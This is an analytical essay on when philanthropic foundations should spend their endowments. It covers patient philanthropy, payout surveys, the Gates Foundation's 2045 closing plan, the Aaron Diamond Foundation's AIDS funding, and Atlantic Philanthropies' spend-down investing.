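The gain from waiting is much smaller than the growth of the money suggests. At 6%, an endowment grows about 340-fold in a century, but if the cost of doing good rises by 4% a year, the donor can do only about seven times as much good. Over longer periods, even a small gap between the two rates makes a very large difference. In Trammell's most extreme example, a donor waits 279 years and then gives to ordinary investors, who by then are 250 times richer than today's. At a return of 4.4%, the money has grown 165,000-fold, and on utilitarian assumptions it does slightly more good than giving the original sum to the world's poorest people now. Trammell uses the example to show that waiting could do more good than giving now even if extreme poverty disappears,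 not to recommend such a gift.

He gives two further reasons. People keep learning how to do good, so c can fall as well as rise. He points out that GiveWell, which evaluates charities, once estimated that its top recommendation saved a life for about $3,400, and later recommended another at about $2,000. He also thinks now is unlikely to be the time when money matters most. He finds it a little suspicious that donors to global poverty, animal welfare and the prevention of human extinction had all concluded that their own cause was uniquely pressing. That is a good reason to ask each group for specific evidence, but it can't show that any one of them is wrong.

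Trammell (2020) argues in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* that patient donors must also consider how the timing of their spending changes when other funders spend. When the pandemic began, he thought patient donors should hold back, because governments and less patient donors would readily fund the response to a crisis that would do most of its damage within a few years.

One reply, *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, starts from a donor with $10 billion. If he gives it to poor people now and they invest it at 7%, they will have $8.68 trillion in 2126, so his foundation has no advantage as an investor. If they would rather spend the money, a donor who waits is overruling them. Trammell's case holds only if poor people give their descendants too little weight and a donor may correct for that.

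An ordinary perpetual foundation isn't patient in Trammell's sense, since it spends roughly its whole real return every year. Kramer wants steady funding in every generation, while Trammell wants foundations to spend very little until a much better opportunity comes along.

### What foundation leaders have told surveyors

In the Center for Effective Philanthropy's surveys, now about ten years old, only one in six chief executives saw substantial promise in spending down. Loh and Buteau report that another 19% were unsure in 2016, a higher share than for any other practice in that survey.

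A later international survey, *Strategic Time Horizons*, asked foundations about their lifespans. According to GrantStation's *Is It Time to Kill the Golden Goose?*, 8% were considering a switch from perpetuity to a limited life, and 20% had debated it and decided against it. Among foundations created in the 2010s, 44% had a limited life from the start, compared with 16% of those created in the 2000s. Some short-lived foundations from the 2000s had presumably closed before the survey, which would exaggerate the rise.

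The center has more recently asked about payout, because federal cuts in 2025 put many American nonprofits in trouble. *A Sector in Crisis* (Buteau, Smith Arrillaga and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of nonprofits had lost funding from at least one source. In the same round of surveys, 87% of foundations had seen more demand for their money and 30% had raised their payout in response, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Are Funders Doing Enough to Help Beleaguered Nonprofits?* (2025). Of the 763 chief executives the center approached, 227 replied (Center for Effective Philanthropy, 2026), and those who had raised their payout may have been more likely to do so.

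### A higher payout with no closing date

A foundation can also spend more than the minimum without setting a closing date. The Marguerite Casey Foundation in Seattle, which supports community organising, plans to give at least $500 million over the next ten years, or $50 million a year, which is 50% more than its average over the previous decade. Pollard (2026) reports in *Marguerite Casey Foundation plans to give at least $50M annually* that it will give even more in years when its investments return 10% or better. Its president, Carmen Rojas, had concluded from a burst of spending in 2025 that "we could give out more money and exist for a long time".

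In that burst the foundation gave $130 million from an endowment of about $870 million. By April 2026 the endowment was back to about $825 million, and the foundation's head of investments said it had made back what it spent. Kramer would compare the $825 million with the roughly $930 million that the same returns would have left if the foundation had given its usual $33 million or so.

The new plan starts by paying out about 6% of assets a year. If the foundation raises the $50 million with inflation and earns a real return of 5%, its money will last about 36 years, not counting running costs. At 3%, it will last about 23 years. Rojas is right that this is a long time, but the money will last forever only if returns are unusually good.

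The MacArthur Foundation has instead raised the percentage of its assets it pays out each year, and paying out a percentage never quite empties an endowment. In *Set it at Six*, the foundation promised to pay out at least 6% in both 2025 and 2026. It had budgeted $457 million for 2025, or 5%, and spent $647 million, or 7.1%, including loans and investments made for charitable purposes, according to its *FAQ* (2026). *Increasing Our Charitable Giving Through 2028* (2026) extends the 6% rate, which should add about $190 million over 2027 and 2028. The McKnight Foundation's *Why McKnight Increased Our Giving, and Why We’re Speaking Up About It* reports a payout above 7% in 2024.

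Mintz and Hagle cite a study that compared hypothetical foundations from 1950 onwards. For nearly two decades, one that paid out 6% a year made larger annual grants than one that paid out 5%. By 1968, the 5% foundation was making the larger grants, because its endowment had grown so much more. Mintz and Hagle still consider a higher payout compatible with perpetuity, because a foundation that shrinks from $8 billion to $5 billion can last forever and do useful work.

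Bolduc (2026), in *The Debate That Belongs in Every Foundation Boardroom Right Now*, looked at ten of the largest perpetual funders. All held more money than in 2019, and most held more even after inflation, although many had raised their giving during the pandemic. But Kramer, writing in 2020, reported that 27 large foundations had averaged returns of only 5.8% a year since the Great Recession, too little to cover a 5% payout and inflation. Bolduc was writing after three years of double-digit stock market growth. A board that set its payout by either record would be assuming that the next decade will resemble it.

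### Whether a foundation that can wait ever stops waiting

MacArthur and Marguerite Casey are exceptions, and critics of open-ended foundations argue that most boards will wait if they are free to. Sato (2026), in *Foundation giving is up*, reports that the median payout among independent foundations surveyed by Candid, a research group, has been 5% for five years running, through a pandemic and high inflation. One respondent said the foundation "backed into" the rate by working out the legal minimum. *We’re researchers tracking the nonprofit crisis. Philanthropy’s response is not enough* (Smith Arrillaga and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 65% of independent foundations surveyed by the Center for Effective Philanthropy in May and June 2026 called their payout that year typical.

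Of the 288 foundations that gave Candid a figure for 2025, about half paid out between 5% and 5.4%, but a third paid out 6% or more. Since only 8% of foundations answered the survey, the true shares could be quite different. The largest foundations do seem to stay close to the minimum. In *Gilded Giving 2026*, a report advocating higher payouts, Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026) put the median at 5.1% in 2024 for the 144 foundations with more than $1 billion. They contrast this with average annual returns of 7.2% over five years. But prices rose by more than 4% a year over that period, so a foundation that earned 7.2% and paid out 5% was losing purchasing power.

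Kramer and Klausner disagree about whether a board that is free to set its own rate of spending will tend to spend quickly or slowly. Kramer thinks it will be tempted to overspend, because today's trustees and staff get the gratitude while their successors are left with less money. Klausner thinks donors like the idea of immortality and managers like the prestige of a large endowment, so both prefer to spend slowly. The payout figures fit Klausner's view better. Kramer could answer that they show spending rules working, since he recommends such rules to curb the temptation to overspend.

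Hewlett's record on climate change shows how hard it is to depart from such a rule. The foundation was spending $120 million to $130 million a year on the problem while keeping its total spending to around 5% of assets. A critic, David Callahan, asked why it would not draw on its capital to address what it regarded as an urgent threat to humanity. Kramer replied that even spending the whole endowment would hardly change the outcome, and that Hewlett would consider spending more if that could bring in other large funders. That answer is reasonable for a foundation that is small relative to the problem, but it would be just as reasonable in later years, so a board that relies on it may never decide to spend more.

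## The case for spending while a problem can still be changed

Hewlett's leaders could regard climate change as urgent and still hold back most of the endowment without contradicting themselves. A problem is urgent if it is doing serious harm now, and a funder can believe that while expecting its money to do more good later.

Suppose a foundation can save 200 children from malaria now, or invest the money at a real return of 5% and save about 530 in twenty years at the same cost per child. Children will be dying in both years, so urgency alone isn't a reason to spend now. The foundation also needs a reason to think its money will do more good now than later. For example, mosquitoes might be growing resistant to insecticide, which would soon make each child much more expensive to save. Even then, any money the foundation held back would still save some children later.

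Foundations that have set a closing date because of a problem have mostly claimed only that the problem is urgent and that money works better now. The claim that money will be useless after a certain point is much stronger. If that is true, a foundation should spend everything beforehand, even on projects it considers mediocre. Some AI safety donors believe something close to this about the arrival of AGI.

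### How the Gates Foundation arrived at 2045

Bill Gates promised in *My new deadline* (May 2025) to give away virtually all his wealth over the next 20 years. The Gates Foundation will close on 31 December 2045.

The Gates Foundation's first charter, from 2000, had a clause about closing "several decades after our deaths", as Gates puts it, meaning his and Melinda's. By 2025 the plan was to close twenty years after their deaths. That is less than "several decades", so the foundation had probably shortened the period at some point, though Gates doesn't mention this. He writes only that he began to rethink the approach a few years ago and, with his board's input, now thinks a shorter timeline will do.

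Under the twenty-year rule, the earliest possible deadline was 2045, and only if both founders had died in the year of the announcement. Gates will be 90 at the end of 2045, and if he died at that age, the old deadline would have been 2065 or later. So the new date probably brings the closing forward by about two decades, and gives grantees a year they can plan around.

Some of Gates's reasons are personal. He quotes Carnegie's line that a man who dies rich dies disgraced, and he calls Chuck Feeney a hero. But he also thinks the foundation can reach its goals sooner if it puts more into its key investments and gives its partners more certainty, and that technology, especially AI, is creating more opportunities to help people than ever before. Mark Suzman, the chief executive, told Mikhail (2025), in *The Gates Foundation will end in 2045*, that the foundation had always tried to address today's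 problems rather than tomorrow's.

Giving partners certainty is a reason to announce a closing date, but not a reason to choose 2045 over 2065. Advances in technology could even be a reason to wait, because if AI makes it cheaper to diagnose a patient or advise a farmer, a dollar will buy more help in 2050 than it does today. Gates could answer that companies won't adapt new tools for people who can't pay, so a funder has to do it while the tools are still being developed. He could point to tuberculosis, since he blames the lack of new drugs and vaccines for it on the disease mostly affecting poor countries. His best reason is his claim that the goals are within reach, because a foundation that eradicates a disease no longer needs money to fight it.

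Governments were cutting aid by tens of billions of dollars when Gates made his announcement, but he describes the cuts as a threat to the plan, not a reason for it. He had started rethinking the date years earlier.

### The $200 billion and the annual budget

Gates expects the foundation to spend more than $200 billion before it closes. Mikhail reports that this includes the endowment, which stood at $77 billion in 2025, the returns on it, and most of his remaining fortune of over $100 billion. The total will depend on markets and inflation. Gates has also promised the foundation any profits he makes from Breakthrough Energy, which invests in clean-energy companies, and TerraPower, which develops nuclear reactors.

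The estimate looks cautious. If the foundation already held the whole $177 billion, a real return of just over 1% a year would let it spend $10 billion a year for twenty years, or $200 billion in all. At 5% it could spend about $14 billion a year. But Gates hasn't handed over most of that fortune yet, and its value could fall.

The Gates Foundation's board approved a record budget of $9 billion for 2026 (Lake (2026), in *Gates Foundation plans to give away $9 billion in 2026*), 3% more than the previous year's $8.74 billion (Fortune (2026)). Suzman said the foundation would spend $9 billion a year for five years, whatever happens in the markets, and expected to spend more each year after that (Beaty (2026), in *Gates Foundation doubles down on foreign aid as U.S. government largely withdraws*). That would leave $155 billion for the last fifteen years, or a little over $10 billion a year.

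Gates calls this doubling the foundation's giving, which is accurate for the totals, since it gave more than $100 billion in its first 25 years and plans to give $200 billion in the next 20. Mikhail's report that annual spending will double is true only compared with the average for those first 25 years, about $4 billion. The foundation was already spending more than twice that average before Gates announced the closing date. A perpetual foundation with the same fortune could also spend about as much, because $9 billion is about 5% of $177 billion.

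That is a slow start for a plan justified by problems that can't wait, but there are sensible reasons to spend some of the money later. A steady budget gives partners the certainty Gates promised, and much of what the foundation is funding isn't ready. Its tuberculosis vaccine is still in trials, so money to deliver it would be of little use yet. Suzman writes in *The road to 2045*, his 2026 annual letter for the Gates Foundation, that a project to breed maize that draws its own nitrogen from the air is at least a decade from farmers' fields.

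The foundation also wants more of its budget to go to grants. It plans to cut up to 500 of its 2,375 posts (about a fifth) by 2030, partly by leaving vacancies unfilled. Its board will review the cuts each year. It has also capped operating costs at $1.25 billion, or about 14% of the budget. DevelopmentAid's *Gates Foundation sets $9 billion annual budget before 2045 closure* reports that, without the cap, these costs were heading towards 18% by the end of the decade. On a $9 billion budget, that four-point difference is $360 million a year.

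### Three goals for twenty years

The foundation's first goal is that no mother, baby or child dies of a preventable cause. Its more modest working target is to halve the number of children who die before the age of five, now about 5 million a year. Gates told Mikhail that the world would certainly do this by 2045. The foundation could meet that target with more than 2 million children still dying each year, many of them from preventable causes.

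The second goal is that the next generation grows up without deadly infectious diseases. Suzman believes the world can eradicate polio and malaria by 2045 and turn tuberculosis and HIV into manageable conditions. Gates had also hoped to eradicate measles, but Suzman doesn't list it. In November 2026 the Gates Foundation's *Foundation Fact Sheet* gave the goal as "controlling or eradicating deadly diseases", which the foundation could meet without eradication.

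More than 70% of the money goes to these two goals, and Suzman expects the share to grow. The third goal is to help hundreds of millions of people escape poverty, through education in the United States and farming in poorer countries.

The foundation is ending other work to concentrate on these goals. Its programme to extend digital banking in Africa and South Asia will finish in 2030. A programme to help Americans out of poverty ended in 2025 after three years. It began with a $460 million commitment and aimed to improve the prospects of 50 million people. According to Beaty, the foundation said it hadn't assessed the programme against that aim.

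AI is the foundation's main area of growth. In September 2026 the foundation committed at least $1 billion over two years, roughly 6% of its budget for the period, to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers. In *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026), Suzman said he expected the figure to rise, but that savings from AI could not make up for the billions governments had cut from global health.

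Those cuts test how much the foundation will change its spending in response to urgent need. In his letter, Suzman writes that deaths from HIV, tuberculosis and malaria had risen, and that 2025 was almost certainly the first year this century in which more children died than the year before. He hopes the setback is temporary and that "generosity can return". If he is right, money should do more good than usual until then, because it could keep clinics open and preserve gains that would be expensive to rebuild. That would be a good reason to spend more in the next few years and less in the 2030s, but Suzman has said the foundation won't change course. He could reply that even a much larger budget would cover only part of the gap, which is close to what Kramer said about Hewlett and climate change. He might also worry that governments would feel less pressure to restore funding if a private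 foundation stepped in.

### The Aaron Diamond Foundation and AIDS

The Aaron Diamond Foundation gave heavily to AIDS research in New York in the worst years of the epidemic and closed at the end of 1996. The Diamonds had chosen their time limit before AIDS was part of their plans, so the epidemic was not their reason for setting a closing date.

*The Aaron Diamond Foundation*, a Duke University teaching case (Nash 2006), describes how the foundation came to set a closing date. Early in 1984 Aaron Diamond, a property developer, and his wife Irene, a former film story editor, planned their giving while on holiday in Florida. They wanted to support medical research, minority education and culture in New York City, and to spend everything within ten years to have the largest possible effect. Aaron died a few weeks later. The executors, who also sat on the foundation's board, told its new director,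 Vincent McGee, that they did not intend to follow the couple's instructions. Irene spent two years and nearly $20 million of her own money removing them. A new board did not confirm the ten-year limit and fix the closing date until 1986.

At first the medical grants followed her interests, which included heart disease because it had killed her husband. The foundation made two grants of $150,000 for AIDS research in late 1985, but AIDS was not yet a priority. Alfred Gellhorn, a medical educator who advised the foundation, argued that it should be. He told the board that the government and other foundations were already spending heavily on heart disease and cancer research, while AIDS researchers had very little funding. McGee thought that fear and homophobia were holding back public money, and that a modest private foundation could get the research started.

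By June 1987 New York had more than 10,000 diagnosed AIDS cases, almost a third of the national total. That October the city's health commissioner asked the foundation to organise a group of funders to pay for a research laboratory. Jane Silver, who later ran the Irene Diamond Fund, told Abramsky in an interview for *Give It Away* that Irene Diamond thought a group would take forever and decided to do it herself. According to Rockefeller University, the foundation put up $11 million in 1989, and the laboratory opened in 1991.

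The foundation spent $50 million on AIDS research in all, making it the largest private supporter of that research in the country, according to Noozhawk. McGee says the research would have been delayed without large sums.

He and Gellhorn thought money would do more for AIDS research in 1987 than in 1997 because hardly anyone else was funding it yet. They didn't claim that later money would be useless, and Irene Diamond evidently didn't think it would be. In 1994 she set up a second fund with HIV research as one of its main causes, and after her death in 2003 it paid for clean-needle programmes.

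It is hard to say how much the closing date contributed. With nine years left, a slow coalition was less attractive, and McGee thought the deadline freed his staff from worrying about long-term job security. But Irene Diamond disliked committees anyway, and a perpetual foundation could have made the same $11 million grant. Silver doubts that spending down by itself makes funders better at strategy. She thinks a funder needs a clear goal, whether long-term or short-term.

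### Smaller funders that cited urgency

The Fund for Democratic Communities in Greensboro, North Carolina, decided in 2010 to close in 2020. One of its directors, Marnie Thompson, told Loh and Buteau that in the middle of an ecological, social and economic crisis it seemed foolish to spend only 5% of assets a year. Her colleague Ed Whitfield added that they didn't want to depend on the stock market and the stability of the American economy. A foundation working on any cause could share his worry that its money might lose value. After deciding to close, the fund missed its spending targets for four years.

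In 2008, Paul Brainerd decided to close his Seattle conservation foundation in 2020. According to its codirector Ann Krumboltz, he was worried about the urgency of environmental problems and believed that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. He also wanted to see change in his lifetime, which was Feeney's reason too and would apply equally to a problem that could wait. The financial crisis then cut the endowment, but annual grants stayed close to their earlier level during the spend-down. A perpetual foundation with the same losses would probably have had to cut its grants, so the decision to close helped maintain the foundation's giving, though people might have expected a funder worried about urgency to increase it.

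In September 2026 the Wallace Global Fund (2026) announced that it would spend its entire endowment to support frontline movements. It challenged other foundations to pay out more "to meet this moment". If the fund thought money would soon be useless, it would probably have asked them to spend everything too.

John Hunting's Beldon Fund, an environmental funder that planned to close after ten years, had a more developed argument. Its former president Bill Roberts told Abramsky that Hunting thought time was running out on problems such as climate change, and expected early spending to achieve more than the same money spread over a long period. Roberts also said that chances for social change come unevenly, and that a funder should put everything it has into them when they appear. But Hunting assumed that other donors' money would follow after his fund closed, so he can't have thought it would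 be too late to act by then.

The Chorus Foundation, which supported climate and social-justice movements, came closest to claiming that later money would be useless. It replaced a vague plan to close within its founder's lifetime with a firm ten-year one. According to the Guerrilla Foundation's account, Chorus reasoned that saving money for a distant future deprives people now of the power they need to ensure a liveable future at all. Read literally, this means that money could arrive too late to matter. But the account gives no year when that would happen and doesn't link the ten-year plan to any estimate of it.

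| Funder | Is the problem urgent? | Does money work better now? | Will money be useless later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation | Yes | Yes, because the goals are within reach | No, it hopes new donors will take over |
| Aaron Diamond Foundation | Yes, but it chose its time limit first | Yes, because few others were funding AIDS research | No, Irene Diamond's next fund continued the work |
| Fund for Democratic Communities | Yes | Yes | Not claimed |
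| Brainerd Foundation | Yes | Yes | Not claimed |
| Wallace Global Fund | Yes | Implied | Not claimed |
| Beldon Fund | Yes | Yes, because early action pays off more | No, it expected other donors to follow |
| Chorus Foundation | Yes | Yes | Suggested, without a date |

### Urgency is easy to assert

Thompson's crisis was real, but a foundation director could have made a similar argument in 1932 or 1968, and donors to almost any cause can point to a critical moment. Trammell's suspicion of donors who all find their own cause uniquely pressing applies here too.

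One way to test such a claim is to ask what exactly will get worse or more expensive, and how soon. Gellhorn could answer by pointing to who was paying for which research. Writing for the Center for Effective Philanthropy, McFerrin and Zeno advise foundation boards to settle their strategy and ask how long meaningful progress on their problem takes before choosing a timeline. The Diamonds chose their timeline first, and were fortunate that a problem suited to a ten-year foundation turned up.

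Roberts's point about uneven opportunities is a good argument for spending heavily at certain moments, but it doesn't support a fixed closing date. A foundation that accepted this argument should keep money in reserve for the next opportunity, whereas one that must close in ten years can only use the opportunities that arise in that time. Hunting's best defence is that boards that are free to wait for a better moment tend to keep waiting, as the payout figures suggest, and a closing date at least guarantees that the money gets spent.

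### Goals that may outlast the funder

The campaign to eradicate polio began in 1988, when the disease was paralysing 1,000 children a day. By May 2025, 10 new wild cases had been recorded that year, and the virus was endemic only in Pakistan and Afghanistan. The Gates Foundation had committed over $6.2 billion and still could not say what year polio would be eradicated. Malaria is a far larger problem, and Gates calls it particularly tricky. If eradicating malaria takes as long as polio has, the work will continue well after 2045.

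Leaving a problem partly solved matters more with infectious diseases than with most other problems. Gates told Mikhail that polio can spread again if funders back off, and that "zero is very much a magic number in eradication". An American aid agency memo from early 2025 estimated that cutting malaria programmes could lead to 15 million extra cases after a year. A foundation that cuts malaria by 95% and then closes leaves others to pay for keeping it down.

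The foundation's leaders can reply that they plan to end programmes early enough for partners to take over, and to fund products cheap enough for poorer countries to keep using. They could also point out that a child saved by a vaccine benefits even if the disease is never eradicated. But this is true of a vaccine paid for in any year, so it doesn't help the foundation choose between closing in 2045 and closing later.

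The hope that others will take over is the weakest part of the plan. Gates told Mikhail that the biggest unknown was whether the foundation's fellow donors would stay generous, and he has written that the world won't eradicate polio without American money. In 2026 the United States pledged money to the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, but refused to fund Gavi, the vaccine alliance that the foundation helped create and has supported with $6.1 billion. Suzman hopes that a new generation of philanthropists, perhaps more generous than this one, will take up the foundation's causes. If those philanthropists are needed, money will still be useful after 2045, when the foundation will have none left to give.

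## Can an endowment be run down on schedule?

A foundation that has chosen a closing date has to make its money last until then and have almost none left. This is hard to plan because the level-spending formula assumes the same return every year, and real returns vary a great deal.

### Why a closing date changes how a foundation invests

A perpetual foundation can keep 60% or more of its endowment in assets that are risky or slow to sell, because it needs only about 5% of its money each year. If the market falls, it trims its grants and waits for prices to recover. A foundation with a closing date can't wait the same way, because it has to keep selling.

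Imagine two foundations that each hold $1 billion in shares. The market falls by 30%, stays down for two years and then returns to its old level. The perpetual foundation pays out 5% of its holdings each year, so it spends $35 million in the first year and $33 million in the second. After the recovery it has $903 million, the same as if prices had never moved, but its grantees have received about $29 million less.

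The other foundation has ten years left and has promised $130 million a year. It sells $260 million of shares at the low price and has $629 million once the market has fully recovered. With steady prices it would have had $740 million, so it has permanently lost $111 million, which is most of a year's grants.

A foundation with a closing date needs cash at particular times. Foundations often promise a grant in one year and pay it over several, and a promise not yet fully paid is called a commitment. A foundation may own more than enough to cover its commitments and still run short of cash if much of its wealth is in buildings or private companies. So it has to consider liquidity, meaning how quickly it can sell an asset without a large loss.

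### Atlantic's plan of 2002

Atlantic's trustees relied on projections from their chief investment officer, David Erskine, when they settled on a remaining life of 15 to 18 years. According to Proscio, they expected to spend an average of $400 million a year and to earn 5.6% on the endowment. They put total spending at nearly $7.5 billion, which would take a little more than 18 years at $400 million a year.

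*Operating for Limited Life*, a history by Lurie that Atlantic published, puts Atlantic's 2002 endowment at nearly $4 billion in one chapter and $3 billion in another. The larger figure fits the level-spending formula better. At a return of 5.6%, a foundation needs about $4 billion to spend $400 million a year for 15 years, and $3 billion would run out after ten. Even $4 billion supports only the short end of the trustees' range, because 18 years would take about $4.5 billion.

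The trustees made this plan while share prices were still falling, and they soon cut the annual target to $350 million. Grants would build up over two or three years and then stay level for about ten, until the end of 2016. Atlantic would make its last payments over the next few years and close in about 2020. Staff called this the "steady-state" model, though a member of the investment committee told Proscio that a foundation of Atlantic's size could plan its yearly spending only to within $50 million, or perhaps $100 million.

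### The safe portfolio that Atlantic turned down

Atlantic could have put most of its money into inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and timed them to mature when it would need the cash. Neither a market crash nor inflation could then have done much harm to the plan. But ten-year bonds of this kind paid only about 2% after inflation, and Atlantic expected close to 6% from its other investments.

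An endowment of $4 billion that has to last 15 years supports spending of about $311 million a year at a 2% return and about $401 million at 5.6%. Choosing the safe 2% return would have cut Atlantic's spending by more than a fifth, or about $1.3 billion over the 15 years. At that return, it could instead have kept spending $400 million a year and closed after 11 years.

In 2003 the board approved a compromise in which Atlantic would rely mainly on hedge funds, which are private funds that can bet on falling prices as well as rising ones. It would also keep some private equity, meaning stakes in companies that don't trade on a stock exchange. Philip Coates, who succeeded Erskine, explained in Philanthropy Management's *Achieving closure* (2012) that Atlantic had enough time to earn a decent return but not enough to recover from a large loss. He thought the right hedge funds would hold their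 value better in a bad market. He added that such investments probably suit only larger foundations, which can afford the staff to investigate and monitor them.

### Overspending and the market test of 2005

Atlantic committed less than its $200 million target in 2004. The next year, several exceptional grants took its commitments well above target, and the board asked the investment staff what would happen if this continued. In September 2005, Coates and the chief executive, John Healy, presented a test of the plan. They assumed Atlantic would commit $300 million in 2006 and $350 million a year after that until 2016, and worked out how long the money would last in three kinds of market.

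| Returns after inflation | Grants stay within budget | Grants exceed budget by $20 million a year for four years |
|---|---|---|
| Normal: 6.5% every year | Money lasts through 2016 | Money lasts through 2016 |
| Lacklustre: zero until the end of 2006, then 6.5% | Money lasts through 2016 | One year less |
| Bad: zero in the first year, a 10% loss in the second, then 6.5% | One year less | Two years less |

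The results for grants within budget already account for the overspending up to that point, so Atlantic could absorb it. But one slide said there was "NOT MUCH" room for more unbudgeted grants.

Overspending by $20 million a year for four years comes to $80 million. If Atlantic had invested that money at 6.5%, it would have had about $140 million by the end of 2016, less than half a year's grants. Yet in a lacklustre market the overspending shortened the plan by a year. Atlantic must have had very little money to spare in such a market, even though the projections that assumed it kept to its budget looked comfortable.

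Coates and Healy also pointed out that a dollar lost now does more harm than a dollar lost four years later, because the foundation also loses four years of returns on it. A foundation with a closing date should therefore worry most about overspending early, when the endowment is large and overspending seems easy to afford.

Chuck Feeney preferred spending too fast to spending too slowly. He told the board twice in 2005 that it would be hard to give away $350 million a year and be confident of achieving much. The trustees decided to meet the annual targets and not exceed them, but Atlantic exceeded them in each of the next three years, by more than $100 million in 2008.

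### How Atlantic came through the financial crisis

Strong returns of 14.3% in 2006 and 14.8% in 2007 paid for Atlantic's overspending at first. Towards the end of 2006, the investment committee accepted Coates's recommendation to sell all the foundation's remaining shares, bonds and commodities, worth nearly $750 million. Some observers thought this was too early because the market was still rising steeply.

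During the crisis of 2007 to 2009, Atlantic's endowment fell by 16% from its highest point to its lowest. Many similar institutions lost twice that percentage. If the $750 million had also fallen by 32%, Atlantic would have lost about $240 million of it, or more than eight months of grants at $350 million a year.

The sale fit the 2003 policy, so Atlantic could justify it without predicting the crash, but how much it gained from selling depended on when the crash came. If prices had kept rising until 2012, Atlantic would have missed several years of gains. It was also lucky that its best years came before its worst. A dollar invested at the start of 2006 had grown to $1.31 by the end of 2007, and a 16% fall still left $1.10. Coates told Philanthropy Management that the endowment had been well above its planned path before the crisis, and that the losses brought it back to the path.

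The shortage of cash was more serious. Private equity funds had slowed their payments to investors, and by June 2009 Atlantic owed grantees about $850 million in promised grants. Early that year, the investment staff warned that if Atlantic kept overcommitting, it might have to sell good long-term assets at poor prices. It would sell the easiest assets first, so the rest of the portfolio would become harder and harder to turn into cash. They thought this could cause a crisis in three or four years and, in the worst case, leave Atlantic unable to pay grants it had already promised.

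The Atlantic Philanthropies' *Combined Financial Statements* (2016) for 2009 and 2010 show that the foundation was in danger of running short of cash. At the end of 2009, it had $295 million in cash and owed grantees $708 million. Its portfolio had held its value well in the crash, but almost 90% of its investments and cash was in hedge funds, private equity and similar assets, which were hard to sell quickly.

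### Budgeting for payments

Part of the trouble was that Atlantic budgeted for commitments, not payments. If a foundation commits $350 million every year and pays each grant in five equal annual instalments, it will eventually pay out $350 million a year too. But if it has to pay all of one year's new grants at once, it owes that $350 million plus $280 million in instalments on the previous four years' grants. It then pays out $630 million that year while staying within its budget for commitments.

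Something like this happened at Atlantic, where commitments had been above target since the middle of the decade. Grantees that had lost other funding in the crisis asked for emergency help. The November 2008 US elections then created openings for short policy projects that needed money immediately.

In 2009 Atlantic set limits on annual payments for the first time. It allowed just under $550 million for grants and running costs that year, $500 million in 2010, $450 million in 2011 and $400 million from 2012. It also cut that year's $375 million budget for new commitments by $20 million. Staff had to revise grants they had been planning for months or years.

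Atlantic's managers kept the plan in a spreadsheet that combined expected returns, the cash they could raise from each type of investment, payments due on old grants, and new commitments. When the endowment moved too far from its expected path, they changed future grants so that Atlantic would still finish on time. A senior official told Proscio in late 2009 that the annual figure would change if necessary, but the timeline would not change much.

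### Harvey Dale's proposal

Harvey Dale, Atlantic's first chief executive and still a trustee, questioned whether Atlantic had to convert all its assets to cash. In 2007 he suggested holding riskier and less liquid investments for longer and passing on whatever remained at the end to grantees or other foundations. The recipients could wait for a good price even though Atlantic couldn't. If markets did well, there would be more money for charity.

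Other trustees and managers were sceptical. One trustee called the idea "shadow perpetuity", because the funds would continue after Atlantic had closed. A member of the investment committee asked who would make up the difference if the assets lost value just before the transfer. Several people also doubted that grantees could manage such investments. One thought that a large university like Cornell might be able to, but that most of Atlantic's grantees could not.

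The proposal would have moved the investment risk from Atlantic to its grantees. That might suit a university with a permanent endowment, which can wait out a bad decade, but a small human rights group needs to pay its staff every month. In late 2009 the investment committee moved further from Dale's position when it stopped adding money to Atlantic's least liquid holding, shares in General Atlantic, an investment firm that Feeney had created to manage the foundation's capital.

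### The last years and the final accounts

Christopher Oechsli became Atlantic's chief executive in 2011, and his staff built a new model with three scenarios for investment returns. They based spending on a cautious scenario, which assumed low returns and limits on how much of its assets Atlantic could turn into cash, and released more money for grants as the markets held up.

The board also dropped the old plan to taper grants off over the last few years and decided to finish with a burst of large ones, according to *Harvest Time for the Atlantic Philanthropies* (Proscio, 2014). The closing date didn't change, but most of the regular programmes had to finish earlier than planned to make room for the new grants. The largest of these paid for the Atlantic Fellows, a set of programmes that train people to work on social and health problems. Lurie reports that Atlantic committed $660 million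 to them in 2015 and 2016, more than three-quarters of its total commitments in those two years.

Atlantic's net assets were what it owned minus what it owed, and what it owed included most of the grants it had promised. Most grants therefore reduced net assets when Atlantic promised them, even if it paid them years later.

| End of year | Net assets | Grants promised but not yet paid |
|---|---|---|
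| 2009 | $2.29 billion | $708 million |
| 2010 | $2.09 billion | $651 million |
| 2015 | $826 million | $562 million |
| 2016 | $297 million | $549 million |
| 2018 | About $172 million | About $396 million |

The Atlantic Philanthropies reported that its net assets were down to $1.47 billion by the end of 2012. They fell to $1.27 billion by the end of 2014, and then by almost $1 billion in two years, which left little room to absorb market losses. From 2015, managers counted anything other than cash at 5% to 25% below its stated value, and they set money aside for legal claims and other surprises.

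They also began to sell. Lurie writes that moving to cash could have meant giving up tens of millions of dollars in earnings. That seems about right, since a 6% return on the $991 million Atlantic had in hedge funds and private equity at the end of 2015 would have been $59 million a year. But a large loss at that stage would have left Atlantic unable to pay grants it had promised, and it had no later years in which to cut back.

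Leaving these investments cost Atlantic very little. The Atlantic Philanthropies' *Combined Financial Statements* (2017) report 2016 proceeds of $990 million, almost exactly what Atlantic had thought the investments were worth a year earlier. The private equity had been a poor investment by then. Atlantic valued what was left at $178 million, compared with a cost of $605 million. That probably makes the whole programme look worse than it was, because funds tend to sell their successful companies first.

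Atlantic transferred some of it directly to grantees instead of selling it all for cash. It still owed Cornell $120 million of a $350 million grant for a new campus in New York, and it settled the debt by giving the university its remaining private equity, worth nearly $160 million. Cornell repaid the difference of almost $40 million over the following year, as the investments produced cash. Atlantic also gave an apartment complex in San Francisco to the University of California, and its office building in Bermuda to a local community foundation. With Cornell, it used Dale's method at the university his critics had named as an exception, but it did so to get rid of risk, whereas Dale wanted to take more risk for a higher return.

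By the end of 2016, Atlantic had about $825 million in cash, bonds and money due from sales, and more than half of the grants it still owed were due in 2019 and 2020. It kept the money in cash and short-term investments until those grants came due. In 2018 it still had $172 million beyond what it had promised, according to The Atlantic Philanthropies' *Financials*.

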